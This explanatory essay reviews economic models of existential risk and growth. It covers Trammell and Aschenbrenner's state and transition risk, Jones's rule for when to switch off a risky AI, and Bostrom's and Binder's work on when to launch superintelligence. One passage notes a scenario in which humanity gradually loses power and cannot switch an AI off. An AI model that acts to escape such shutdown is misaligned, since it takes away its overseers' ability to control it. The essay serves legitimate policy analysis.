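The case for preventing a collapse is stronger than the case for slightly faster progress. Ord estimates that bringing progress forward by a year through ordinary means might take about as much effort as everyone alive working for a year. In the discussion of Ord's chapter, MacAskill noted that a catastrophe that returned the world to pre-industrial technology could delay progress by thousands of years in expectation. If the date of humanity's end is fixed, avoiding such a delay could be worth far more than any ordinary advance.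 Ord agreed, and accepted a commenter's suggestion that developing advanced AI sooner might bring nearly everything else forward. He still thought it would be easier to lower existential risk by 0.0001% than to advance AI by a year, especially without adding more risk than the advance was worth.

An advance might also fade before the end. Suppose the one-year lead disappears after year five because further progress depends on something that the burst did not speed up. The years then run 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, for a total of 60, and the weapon arrives on its original date. Ord shows that when the lead is temporary like this, it doesn't matter whether the end is fixed or moving. Many ordinary improvements, including most scientific discoveries, probably work this way. But the reply fails if people invent the weapon while they are still ahead, and it gives little support to anyone who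 wants to move the whole of civilisation forward permanently.

MacAskill raised another possibility: that value depends on a fixed stock of resources that people can use at any time. Speeding up progress would then not reduce the total value, even if the end came sooner. This fits a distant civilisation that stores energy for later better than it fits the present, because people who miss a year of life now cannot save it to live later.

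### Why the growth models give a different answer

Defenders of progress often answer Ord by citing Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who conclude in the 2025 version of their paper that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive. Ord's second case involves a different kind of danger, though it seems to contradict this conclusion.

A state risk is a danger that lasts as long as one stays at a given level of technology. If a level carries a 10% chance of catastrophe per year, passing through it in six months instead of a year roughly halves the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model treats risk this way, so a leap forward removes the risk from the period it skips. If the danger eventually falls far enough for survival to be possible, the leap makes survival more likely.

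A transition risk comes from developing or introducing a new technology. If the step from level 5 to level 6 carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, taking it sooner leaves the chance at 10%. The weapon in Ord's second case is an extreme example, because the step is certain to be fatal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that if the future holds a series of dangerous experiments, merely bringing them forward does not change the probability of catastrophe.

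Ord also recognises that an advance can be good if it skips a year's danger, even when all later danger comes a year sooner. If the skipped year carries a risk r and the rest of the future is worth V, the advance gains about rV and loses the value of one year at today's level. Ord's risk of one in six per century corresponds to a steady 0.18% a year. At that rate, the gain exceeds the loss if the future is worth more than about 550 years at today's level. If the danger stayed at that rate for ever and life never improved, the future would be worth almost exactly that much, and the advance would make no difference. The advance helps if the danger later falls or life gets better.

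Another difference is that Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether a catastrophe ever happens, while Ord adds up the value of the years before it. If the hazard rate never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain however fast progress goes, so an advance doesn't change the answer to their question. It can still be a loss by Ord's measure, because a hazard that rises with technology would probably bring the catastrophe sooner.

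## How faster growth can raise the chance of survival

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model concerns state risk, such as the chance of war each year that nuclear arsenals exist. In the December 2024 version of their paper, they build the model first without a safety policy and then with one.

### Danger that depends on the level of technology

In the first stage, the hazard rate δ(A) depends only on the level of technology, A. Technology includes protective knowledge, so a given level might bring the ability both to engineer pathogens and to detect new diseases early. The hazard can rise or fall as A increases, but it is never zero.

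One can add up cumulative risk, X, level by level instead of year by year, multiplying the hazard at each level by the time society spends there:

X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

Here dA/dt is the speed of progress, so dividing by it gives the time spent at each level of technology. Suppose the hazard is 0.2% a year over some range of levels. Crossing that range in 50 years adds 0.1 to cumulative risk, while crossing it in 25 adds 0.05. Because speed affects only the time spent at each level, moving faster through any range cannot raise cumulative risk.

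This is true even if the next period is more dangerous than the present one, because humanity would have reached the dangerous levels anyway and faster growth moves it through them more quickly. People living through a speed-up would see the hazard rise sooner and might wrongly conclude that their chances had worsened.

A permanent speed-up in growth can make lasting survival possible where it otherwise would not be, whereas a temporary one improves the chance of survival only if the hazard would have fallen fast enough anyway. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year today and halves whenever technology doubles. If technology advances by a fixed amount each century, equal to today's level, the hazard falls too slowly and the chance of survival shrinks towards zero. If technology instead grows by 1% a year, which is the same pace at the start, the hazard adds up to 0.1 over all future time, and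 humanity has about a 90% chance of never suffering the catastrophe.

If technology runs 10% ahead for only a few years and then returns to its old path, society faces the hazard of a higher level of technology during those years without skipping any dangerous stage. This lowers the chance of survival if danger is still rising with technology.

### Why standing still is dangerous

If technology stops advancing for good, the hazard at that level of technology never goes away, and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the next century's nuclear standoffs, dirty industrialisation and biological dangers again. If such shocks happened often enough, one of these repeated centuries would presumably end in catastrophe.

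Aschenbrenner made the case for a general audience in "Securing posterity", an essay for the magazine *Works in Progress*. He sums up the thesis on his page about the essay, *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety." MacAskill makes a similar argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without a rope, who will eventually fall if they stay put.

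These arguments are strongest against stopping permanently. A pause of T years at a hazard of δ adds δ × T to cumulative risk, so ten years at 0.1% a year would add 0.01 and lower the chance of survival by about 1% of its value. The loss may be smaller still. Ord's one-in-six estimate of the risk this century is a poor guide to the risk during a pause, because most of it comes from AI systems and pathogens that nobody had built when he made the estimate. If the hazard during a pause were 1% a century, pausing for a hundred years would lower the chance of survival by about as much as the ten-year pause above. The forum post *Safe Stasis Fallacy* agrees that people wrongly treat stagnation as the safe default, but describes the choice as one between two risks, with no general answer about which is greater.

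### Why a richer society buys more safety

The second stage lets society give up some consumption for safety. This is a reason to expect later levels of technology to be safer, which the first stage lacked.

Technology A now sets the most that society could consume, and x is the fraction it does consume:

C = A × x

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

The constant δ̄ sets the scale of the hazard. The exponent α measures how quickly the hazard rises with technology if x stays the same, and β measures how quickly it falls as society gives up consumption. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard, and halving x cuts it to a quarter. So if technology doubles and society keeps its old level of consumption, spending everything extra on safety, x halves and so does the hazard.

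This works only if β is greater than α, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume. Otherwise the hazard could keep falling only if consumption fell towards zero, which they regard as another way of destroying civilisation, and the speed of growth would not affect whether catastrophe happened. That explains why the case where β is greater than α is the interesting one, but it is not evidence that β is greater in reality.

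A planner, an imaginary decision-maker for the whole society, chooses x at every date to maximise expected wellbeing, discounted at some rate. Giving up 1% of consumption costs an amount of wellbeing proportional to C^(1−γ), where γ is the curvature of utility. It also lowers the hazard by β%. The value of that reduction depends on v, the value the planner places on the whole future. Once safety spending has begun, the planner sets it so that costs and benefits balance:

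C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v

If gamma is above 1, a richer society loses less wellbeing by giving up 1% of its consumption. The future also becomes more valuable, because people will live better. Both changes favor spending more on safety, which is why Trammell and Aschenbrenner call safety a luxury. In their calibration, a year of life today is worth about four times a person's yearly consumption. For people who consumed ten times as much, it would be worth about seventeen times their yearly consumption.

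When technology is at a low level, the first 1% of consumption is worth more than the safety it would buy, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. Past a certain level of technology, the planner starts to spend and the hazard falls. This rise and fall is the existential risk Kuznets curve, which resembles the pattern some economists expect for pollution as countries develop.

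Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that the switch from rising to falling hazard is unrealistically sharp, because the hazard rises only while society does nothing to reduce it. If the first small sacrifices were more effective, spending on safety and the hazard could rise together for a while before the hazard fell. The long-run behaviour would be the same.

None of this requires the planner to care much about the distant future. Faster growth can lower the hazard before it makes anyone richer, because a planner who expects a better future has more reason to protect it now.

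### Why gamma has to be greater than 1

Rearranging the planner's condition shows whether the hazard falls quickly enough for lasting survival:

δ = C^(1−γ) ÷ (β × v)

If gamma is greater than 1, consumption can improve life only up to a limit, so the value of the future stops growing, while C^(1−γ) keeps shrinking as consumption rises. When technology grows exponentially, the hazard eventually falls exponentially too, and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely.

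If γ is exactly 1, C^(1−γ) stays at 1 and the value of the future grows linearly over time. The hazard then falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, which is too slow to keep the chance of surviving forever above zero.

When gamma is below 1, wellbeing has no ceiling, so the future gains value as fast as the cost of protecting it rises, and the hazard settles at a constant. With gamma at 0.5 and the other values that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use in their simulation, this constant is 0.5% a year, which would make catastrophe certain eventually and give civilisation about 200 more years on average. A society that stopped growing at a hazard of 0.1% a year would also be certain to face catastrophe eventually, but after about 1,000 years on average.

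Trammell and Aschenbrenner set gamma to 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics, and cite several studies to support a value above 1. One study infers the curvature of utility from how people's working hours respond to pay. Such studies use data from people at existing incomes, but the model uses the same value for people hundreds or thousands of times richer.

### A 65% chance of survival

The simulation in the December 2024 version starts in 1949, when Trammell and Aschenbrenner think a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and treats year 75 as the present. Technology grows by 2% a year, the planner discounts the future at 2% a year, gamma is 1.5, alpha is 1 and beta is 2. They set today's hazard at about 0.1% a year to match a figure in Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. The hazard peaks at almost 0.18% a year about 25 years from now.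 The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%.

The hazard declines slowly, by 0.4% a year in the long run, so it takes more than 170 years to halve, and over nine tenths of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the peak. A century after the peak, society would be giving up about 70% of what it could consume. It would still consume more than three times as much as today, but the hazard would only have fallen back to about today's level.

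The 65% is more an illustration than a forecast. The authors assumed a value for today's hazard and chose other values partly to place the peak where it would be easy to see.

They also calculate the effect of a sudden ten-year leap in technology, a rise of about 22%. The leap removes ten years of danger, or about 0.011 of cumulative risk, and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. That gain is small given how much effort Ord thinks even a one-year advance would take. Lowering the hazard by about 2.6% in every future year would raise the chance of survival by the same amount.

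Growth can also be too slow for survival. With these parameters, the hazard in the long run is proportional to A^(−0.2), because

(β − α)(γ − 1) ÷ (β + γ − 1) = (1 × 0.5) ÷ 2.5 = 0.2

Suppose technology grows in proportion to t^k instead of exponentially. The hazard then falls in proportion to t^(−0.2k), and its sum is finite only if 0.2k is greater than 1, so k has to be greater than 5. In general,

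k > (β + γ − 1) ÷ [(β − α)(γ − 1)]

The December 2024 version misprints β − α as α − β, which would make the threshold minus five. Technology that grew as t^5 would be growing by 5% a year after a century and by 0.5% a year after a millennium. So growth can slow a great deal without ruling out survival, but linear growth in technology is not enough.

This requirement conflicts with Karnofsky's argument that growth must eventually stop. If technology stopped at a million times its present level, which 2% growth would reach in about 700 years, the annual hazard in this calibration would level off at about 0.01%. Humanity would then last about another 10,000 years on average, or about 40,000 if technology stopped at a billion times its present level. Both futures are long by historical standards but far shorter than those Bostrom's argument depends on. The model can still produce an immensely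 long future if technology stops close to the physical limits Karnofsky considered, but he thought growth would probably end well before reaching them.

### How the argument changed between versions

Aschenbrenner wrote the first version alone. He circulated a draft in 2019, and the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford published the working paper in 2020. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that inventors in this model can work on either ordinary technology or safety technology. A larger economy faces a greater risk each year, other things being equal. But faster growth makes people rich enough to care about safety sooner, so society may go through fewer dangerous years. In a passage of "Securing posterity" quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), Aschenbrenner describes this as a smaller area under the risk curve.

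The result depended on what he called the scale effect, which is how the risk changes when consumption and safety grow in the same proportion. The 2024 version, co-written with Trammell, takes technological growth as given and replaces the choice between kinds of invention with the simpler choice of x. It also adds the stage without policy and a separate treatment of transition risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the new model answers Thorstad's complaint that the old one treated consumption as the source of danger. It does so in part, since the hazard now rises with technology whenever x stays the same. But substituting C/A for x gives

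δ = δ̄ × A^(α−β) × C^β

Because β is greater than α, better technology makes the world safer if consumption stays the same. Someone who shares Thorstad's worry can therefore restate it as a doubt about β, since giving up consumption might do little against a technology that is easy to misuse and hard to defend against.

In the version of 23 December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for the growth rate that minimises risk, rather than asking whether an acceleration lowers it. They conclude in the abstract that this rate "may easily be high". Below it, faster progress brings both more consumption and less cumulative risk, so there is no trade-off. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, transition risk can make the safest rate finite, but the rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

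2PM concluded that speed is the only way to reduce exposure to danger. That does not follow, because the safest growth rate could be above zero and still be lower than the present one. The claim also became more cautious between the two versions. In 2024 the authors wrote that concern for survival should typically motivate faster development, but the later result supports speeding up only if growth is currently below the safest rate. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes a further version from January 2026 as showing that faster development can lower cumulative risk when stagnation is not safe. The 65% chance of survival and the 0.7-point gain come from the December 2024 version.

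### Governments that fall short of the planner

No actual government balances costs and benefits the way the planner does, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that poor policy could weaken or reverse their result. Policy could be short-sighted, for example. The table shows how the simulation changes if the planner discounts the future more heavily and everything else stays the same. The first row is the published result, and the others are approximate calculations from the same equations.

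| Discount rate | Years until the hazard peaks | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25 | 65% |
| 5% | 54 | 44% |
| 20% | 97 | 13% |

Even with a discount rate of 20%, the hazard eventually falls and survival remains possible, so the basic result does not require a far-sighted government. But survival depends far more on the quality of policy than on the speed of growth. At that rate, a ten-year leap would raise the chance of survival by less than 0.2 percentage points, while governing as patiently as the planner in the first row would raise it by about 50.

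A government can also be late. Suppose that once safety spending has begun, the fraction of consumption given up is always the one that would have been right L years earlier. Faster growth still shortens the time at each level, but it also lets technology get further ahead of policy. With the simulation's parameters, cumulative risk from then on is proportional to

exp(1.2 × g × L) ÷ g

where g is the growth rate of technology. (The planner would cut x by 0.6% for each 1% rise in technology, and β doubles the effect on the hazard.) The expression is smallest when g = 1 ÷ (1.2 × L). If policy lags by ten years, the safest growth rate is about 8% a year, well above the 2% in the simulation. If it lags by more than about 42 years, 2% is already too fast.

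*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that extinction risk acts like extra impatience, because investments are useful only if someone survives to benefit, and that greater danger therefore weakens the incentive to prevent it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model already includes this effect, but a hazard of 0.1% a year makes little difference next to a discount rate of 2%. The effect could matter a great deal in a world much more dangerous than the simulated one. If people expected a lasting hazard of 5% a year, it would cut the value they placed on the future by more than two thirds.

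A single planner also has no rivals. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the 2019 draft, one participant objected that states, however rich, may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered.

The basic idea that people want more safety as they grow richer has better support. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, says that rising incomes seem to make societies invest more in safety and make war less likely. It attributes this to risk aversion, since people who get richer will pay a growing share of their wealth to avoid a catastrophic loss or to live longer.

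### Whether the peak is too high to cross

A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* accepted that getting through the dangerous period faster could reduce the total risk, but thought the argument probably fails if the risk peaks high enough. The commenter was thinking of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.

If humanity is going to cross the peak in risk regardless, a higher peak makes it more valuable to cross quickly. Suppose the hazard is 10% a year throughout the crossing. Humanity then has about a 14% chance of surviving if the crossing takes 20 years and a 37% chance if it takes 10. But a society that stays at a hazard of 0.1% a year can expect to last about 1,000 years, so anyone who cares mainly about the next few generations would rather not cross yet.

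People who care about the very long run might also want to wait, if waiting makes it safer to cross the dangerous period. A century of waiting at 0.1% risk a year adds 0.1 to cumulative risk, while a 20-year crossing at 10% a year adds 2. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the danger of the crossing by more than a twentieth. It cannot lower that danger in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first stage, where protective knowledge is part of technology and stops advancing when the rest of technology does. They point out that their result covers only an acceleration that speeds up everything relevant to safety by the same amount.

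In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a case where safety knowledge can grow while capabilities are held back. An AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. Slowing development adds months of exposure to the current AI model, as in any model of state risk, but it also gives safety research more time before stronger AI models arrive. In one scenario, the company first puts all its computing power into safety, then follows its original development path after a delay. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to meet set limits on monthly risk and on delay, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The scenario relies on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, so its numbers are no firmer than Trammell and Aschenbrenner's.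 But it shows how much the effect of slowing down can change when safety can improve without general technological progress.

Gan's companion paper also gives a reason to doubt that safety spending should rise with wealth. In its model, the company should do the most safety work early on, relative to the computing power it gives customers, because knowledge gained early protects against all later danger. This result differs from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's partly because the danger in Gan's model ends after a limited takeoff period, whereas their planner has to keep spending on safety forever.

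Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that the hazard changes smoothly with technology and that the planner responds immediately. A single invention that multiplied the hazard within months would leave the planner little time to respond.

### Why this is not a case against regulation

*AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please! about the paper's December 2024 version, told policymakers that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all. The paper does not support that conclusion about AI in particular, because its results concern faster or slower movement along the whole path of technology. Slowing one dangerous technology while the rest continue changes the path. The authors recommend well-targeted measures against risk that do little to slow general progress.

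Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth helps largely because it brings severe regulation sooner. If society never gave up any consumption for safety (x = 1), the hazard in the simulation would keep rising by 2% a year. Humanity would have about an even chance of lasting another 130 years. Catastrophe would eventually be certain, and faster growth would only bring it sooner. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that faster growth raises the hazard in a world run by advanced AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk.

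## When each new technology is itself the danger

Faster progress shortens society's exposure to state risk, but it may not reduce transition risk, the danger of introducing new technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner associate transition risk with two earlier works. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where some balls represent technologies that could destroy civilisation. *Life and Growth* (2016), by the economist Charles Jones, includes a model like Russian roulette, in which each new technology makes people richer but introducing it carries a small chance of killing everyone.

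### Why stopping can matter when speed does not

Suppose each doubling of technology carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. Humanity then has about a 90% chance of surviving ten doublings, whether they take 350 years at 2% growth or 175 years at 4%. Stopping after five doublings would raise the chance to 95%. A society that never stopped would eventually destroy itself, unless the danger of each doubling fell.

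In Jones's roulette model, the planner must decide when to stop developing technology. Richer people gain less from the next invention and have more to lose, and if gamma is above 1, the planner stops at a finite level of technology. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) puts the earlier paper's conclusion more mildly, saying that as societies get richer, it may be best to slow growth or at least to direct invention toward saving lives. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, the 2016 paper does not imply that growth is bad, only that safety is better and that the two compete for the same inventors.

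Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover both kinds of risk with one formula, which adds the speed of development, dA/dt, to the hazard:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × (dA/dt)^ζ × x^β

As before, A is the level of technology and x is the fraction of possible consumption that society actually consumes. The exponent ζ measures how quickly the hazard rises with speed. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard. Society then spends half as long crossing any given range of technology, so the danger of crossing it doubles. In general, if x stays the same, that danger is proportional to

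(dA/dt)^(ζ−1)

Faster development therefore lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. Pure state risk is the case where ζ is 0, and Jones's roulette is the case where ζ is 1.

The value of ζ depends on whether inventions are more dangerous when they are made at the same time than when they are made one after another. Ten laboratories that each run one independent experiment this year pose the same total risk as one laboratory that runs ten over a decade. Running all ten in one year would be riskier if the experiments could interact, or if people needed to learn from each one before starting the next.

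### What a safety policy changes

A planner who sees development speed up will also give up more consumption for safety. For a brief acceleration that comes after safety spending has begun, Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that cumulative risk falls as long as

ζ < 1 + β ÷ (γ − 1)

With the values from the simulation, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, this raises the threshold from 1 to 5. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed would quadruple the yearly hazard without a response, but the planner's extra safety spending holds the increase to about 32%. The crossing also takes half as long, so its total danger falls by about a third instead of doubling.

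A higher gamma lowers the threshold, even though a high gamma makes rich societies cautious. When gamma is high, each further cut in consumption hurts much more than the last, so the planner responds to a speed-up with only a small extra cut. With gamma at 5, the threshold would be 1.5.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula understates the cost of making rapid progress safe. They assume that safety spending protects against every current experiment at once, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases might. But each laboratory needs its own protective equipment, and running two experiments at the same time doesn't make that equipment cheaper. If the acceleration comes before society has started spending on safety, the threshold stays at 1. They claim only that a policy response can make acceleration safer, and expect that in other plausible models a policy response would not.

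Stopping altogether would avoid the transition risk of later technologies but prolong state risk indefinitely. In the December 2025 version, as quoted by 2PM, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard is "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation", meaning ζ > 1 in the formula above. In that case, the safest growth rate balances the two risks.

Suppose growth is 2% a year, state risk and transition risk each make up half of the hazard, and ζ is 2. Halving the growth rate would double the state risk of crossing a given range of technology and halve the transition risk. Doubling the growth rate would do the reverse. Either change would raise the total risk by a quarter, and 2% is the safest rate. The safest rate would be about 0.7% if transition risk made up nine tenths of the hazard, and 6% if it made up one tenth. Since most of the risk in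 Ord's one-in-six estimate comes from technologies that had yet to be built, transition risk may be a large share of the hazard, which could put the safest rate well below the present one.

### When to switch off a dangerous AI

Jones applied the roulette idea to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which appeared in a journal in 2024. He supposes that consumption grows at a rate g while people use an advanced AI, and that each year of use carries a probability δ of human extinction. Society chooses how many years, T, to use it. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and survivors enjoy the higher consumption for ever. Expected wellbeing is proportional to

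exp(−δT) × u(c), where c = c₀ × exp(gT)

Here c₀ is consumption today, u(c) is the wellbeing that consumption c provides, and being dead counts as zero. One more year of use costs δ × u(c) in expected wellbeing. It also brings extra consumption worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one more unit. Society should stop when the cost equals the gain:

u(c) ÷ [c × u′(c)] = g ÷ δ

The left side is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today, based on $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for yearly consumption. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk each year, the right side is 10, so society should use it until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How long that takes depends on gamma:

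| Gamma | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

When gamma is 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Consumption must rise 55-fold to raise the value of a year of life from six to ten. Survivors' lives are then about two thirds better than today's, but after allowing for the one-in-three chance of extinction, the gamble raises expected wellbeing by only about 12%. Wellbeing has a ceiling a sixth above the present American level when gamma is 2, and a twelfth above it when gamma is 3, so even unlimited wealth would be worth only a small risk of extinction.

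Jones says he made up the 1%. If the risk were 2% a year, the ratio would fall to 5, which is less than a year of life is already worth. Society should then never start, for any gamma in the table. The value of a year of life matters just as much. Trammell and Aschenbrenner value it at about four times yearly consumption, which would justify some use even at 2%.

Rich and poor people should also disagree about the gamble. If gamma is 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their consumption and would accept AI at a risk of 2% a year. Someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 times their consumption and would refuse at 1%.

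Population and the discount rate don't affect the stopping rule, because extinction would destroy the same future that growth would improve. The speed of AI progress doesn't affect the total risk either. If growth and risk both doubled, to 20% and 2%, society would use the AI for half as long and end up with the same consumption and the same chance of extinction.

Jones's rule assumes that a society without the AI faces no other existential danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise this assumption in the abstract of their latest version, saying that existing work treats stagnation as perfectly safe. Jones's rule also assumes that people will still be able to switch the AI off when the time comes. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers a scenario in which humanity gradually loses power. People might then be unable to switch the AI off.

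### Why longer lives reverse the caution

Jones's second model asks what one-time risk of extinction would be worth accepting to adopt AI permanently. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100. AI either raises growth to 10% or produces a singularity, meaning infinite consumption at once. It may also halve mortality, so that people live for 200 years on average. The highest acceptable risks are:

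| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Singularity | Singularity and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When gamma is 2 or 3, infinite consumption is worth little more than 10% growth, but longer lives raise the acceptable risk to more than a quarter. An extra year of life does not lose value the way an extra dollar does. Jones uses a net discount rate of 1% a year. Adding mortality of 1% makes the future worth 50 years of present wellbeing (1 ÷ 0.02). Halving mortality raises that to about 67 years (1 ÷ 0.015), which would make up for a 25% risk of extinction even if nobody became richer.

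Giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it if AI does. Jones lowers the net discount rate to −0.45%, which can be negative because he subtracts the birth rate from pure time preference. If AI brings a singularity but no longer lives, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when gamma is 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% when gamma is 3. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises to 91% for both values of gamma.

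This last result depends on what happens to the population. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. If the number of births each year were fixed instead, doubling lifespans would double the population, and he calculates that a utilitarian who did not discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50%. If resources capped the population, longer lives would mean fewer births, and the total years of life would stay the same. Someone who cared only about that total would gain nothing from longer lives and should be as cautious as before.

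Jones also treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person faces the same risk either way. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that counting it as worse could lower the acceptable risks.

### Whether to pause first

In Jones's stopping model, growth ends when people switch the AI off, and waiting does not make the AI safer. Houlden (2024) drops both assumptions in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a forum post that extends the model for readers who value future generations. If the economy can grow by 2% a year without AI, there is less reason to take the risk. In one case, the best length of time to use the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and in another the planner no longer uses it at all.

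Houlden then considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming the AI would bring 30% growth. The pause is worthwhile only when gamma is low, and then only if the planner discounts the future lightly or the pause achieves the larger reduction. At best it adds 3.27% to the value of the future. When it does harm, the loss is around 0.4%.

Jones's stopping rule helps explain why gamma matters so much. With 30% growth and a 1% risk, a planner with log utility would use the AI for about 80 years and accept a 55% chance of extinction. If gamma were 2, the planner would stop after about five years and accept a risk of about 5%. In that case, a pause that makes the AI safer would remove much less danger but still delay growth.

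Houlden also lets the planner choose the length of the pause, assuming each year of pausing cuts the yearly risk by 10% or 20%. In the original results, pausing was worthwhile only if safety improved quickly and either gamma or the discount rate was low. The best pause could then last 5 or 13 years. In August 2025 Houlden announced an error in the code, which had found the best choice only among nearby options. With the corrected code, pausing is worthwhile in some additional cases. A long pause can be worthwhile even where a short one is not, so the original table is not good evidence against pausing.

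Valuing future people does not always make the planner more cautious. In Houlden's version of the stopping rule, population growth of 1% a year while the AI is on exactly offsets a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Houlden notes that this kind of expected-value reasoning endorses repeatedly taking a gamble with a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of slightly more than doubling total welfare, much like the one Dourado put to Cowen.

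### Bostrom's case for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, roughly AI that far surpasses human abilities, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Everyone now alive will die, most within a few decades, and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. The paper counts only the interests of people who already exist.

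Bostrom assumes that these people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence held everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old today, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, the risk at which average life expectancy breaks even. Bostrom does not recommend accepting that much risk. The break-even risk depends heavily on how long people would live and how they value distant years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would be 33%. With the full 1,400 years but a discount rate of 3%, it would be about 44%.

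Bostrom then considers what happens if safety improves during the delay. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts out very high and falls slowly. Delays are longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, because very fast improvement makes a long wait unnecessary, and with very slow improvement people die waiting for little benefit. Discounting usually lengthens the delay, because it reduces the value of the extra centuries of life, but it can shorten the delay if life after superintelligence would be much better. Giving extra weight to the worst off also favors an earlier launch. For many settings, Bostrom suggests developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

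In a preface to the online version, Bostrom says he originally planned to work out the timing that would minimise existential risk as well, but left it for future work. In the discussion afterwards, one commenter expected people to quote the paper as support for acceleration even though it sets aside most of the moral and practical problems. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this stance all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

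### How much depends on whose lives count

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* argues that a one-percentage-point gain in safety could justify a delay of more than 10 million years. His 2026 paper usually recommends waiting less than ten years. The recommendations differ mostly because the 2026 paper leaves out future generations, but also partly because of assumptions about how safety improves and what happens during a delay.

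*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) gives a rule for when to launch AGI. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard. That hazard depends on whose survival is being considered. For humanity as a whole, it is the yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe, while for someone with 40 years left, it is the yearly chance of dying from any cause, about 2.5%.

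The table gives approximate waiting times if the launch risk falls by 10% a year. The row for people now alive uses Bostrom's lifespans. The other rows assume that the only goal is humanity's survival and that a successful launch would end all other existential risks.

| Aim | Launch risk starts at 10% | Launch risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Longest lives for people now alive | no wait | 9 years |
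| Humanity's survival, background hazard 0.1% a year | 23 years | 39 years |
| Humanity's survival, background hazard 1% a year | 1 year | 17 years |

Including future generations can therefore add decades to the best delay, but nowhere near millions of years, because waiting is also dangerous and each further year makes the launch only slightly safer. If the launch risk starts at 10%, raising the background hazard from 0.1% to 1% a year removes most of that added delay. People who agree about whose lives count could therefore disagree just as much about when to launch if they disagree about how dangerous it is to wait.

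Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. Selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks, so he warns that spreading AI safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. A technique that cut the launch risk from 40% to 15% might persuade such an actor to launch immediately, even though everyone else would be safer if the actor waited.

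## How much consumption to give up for safety

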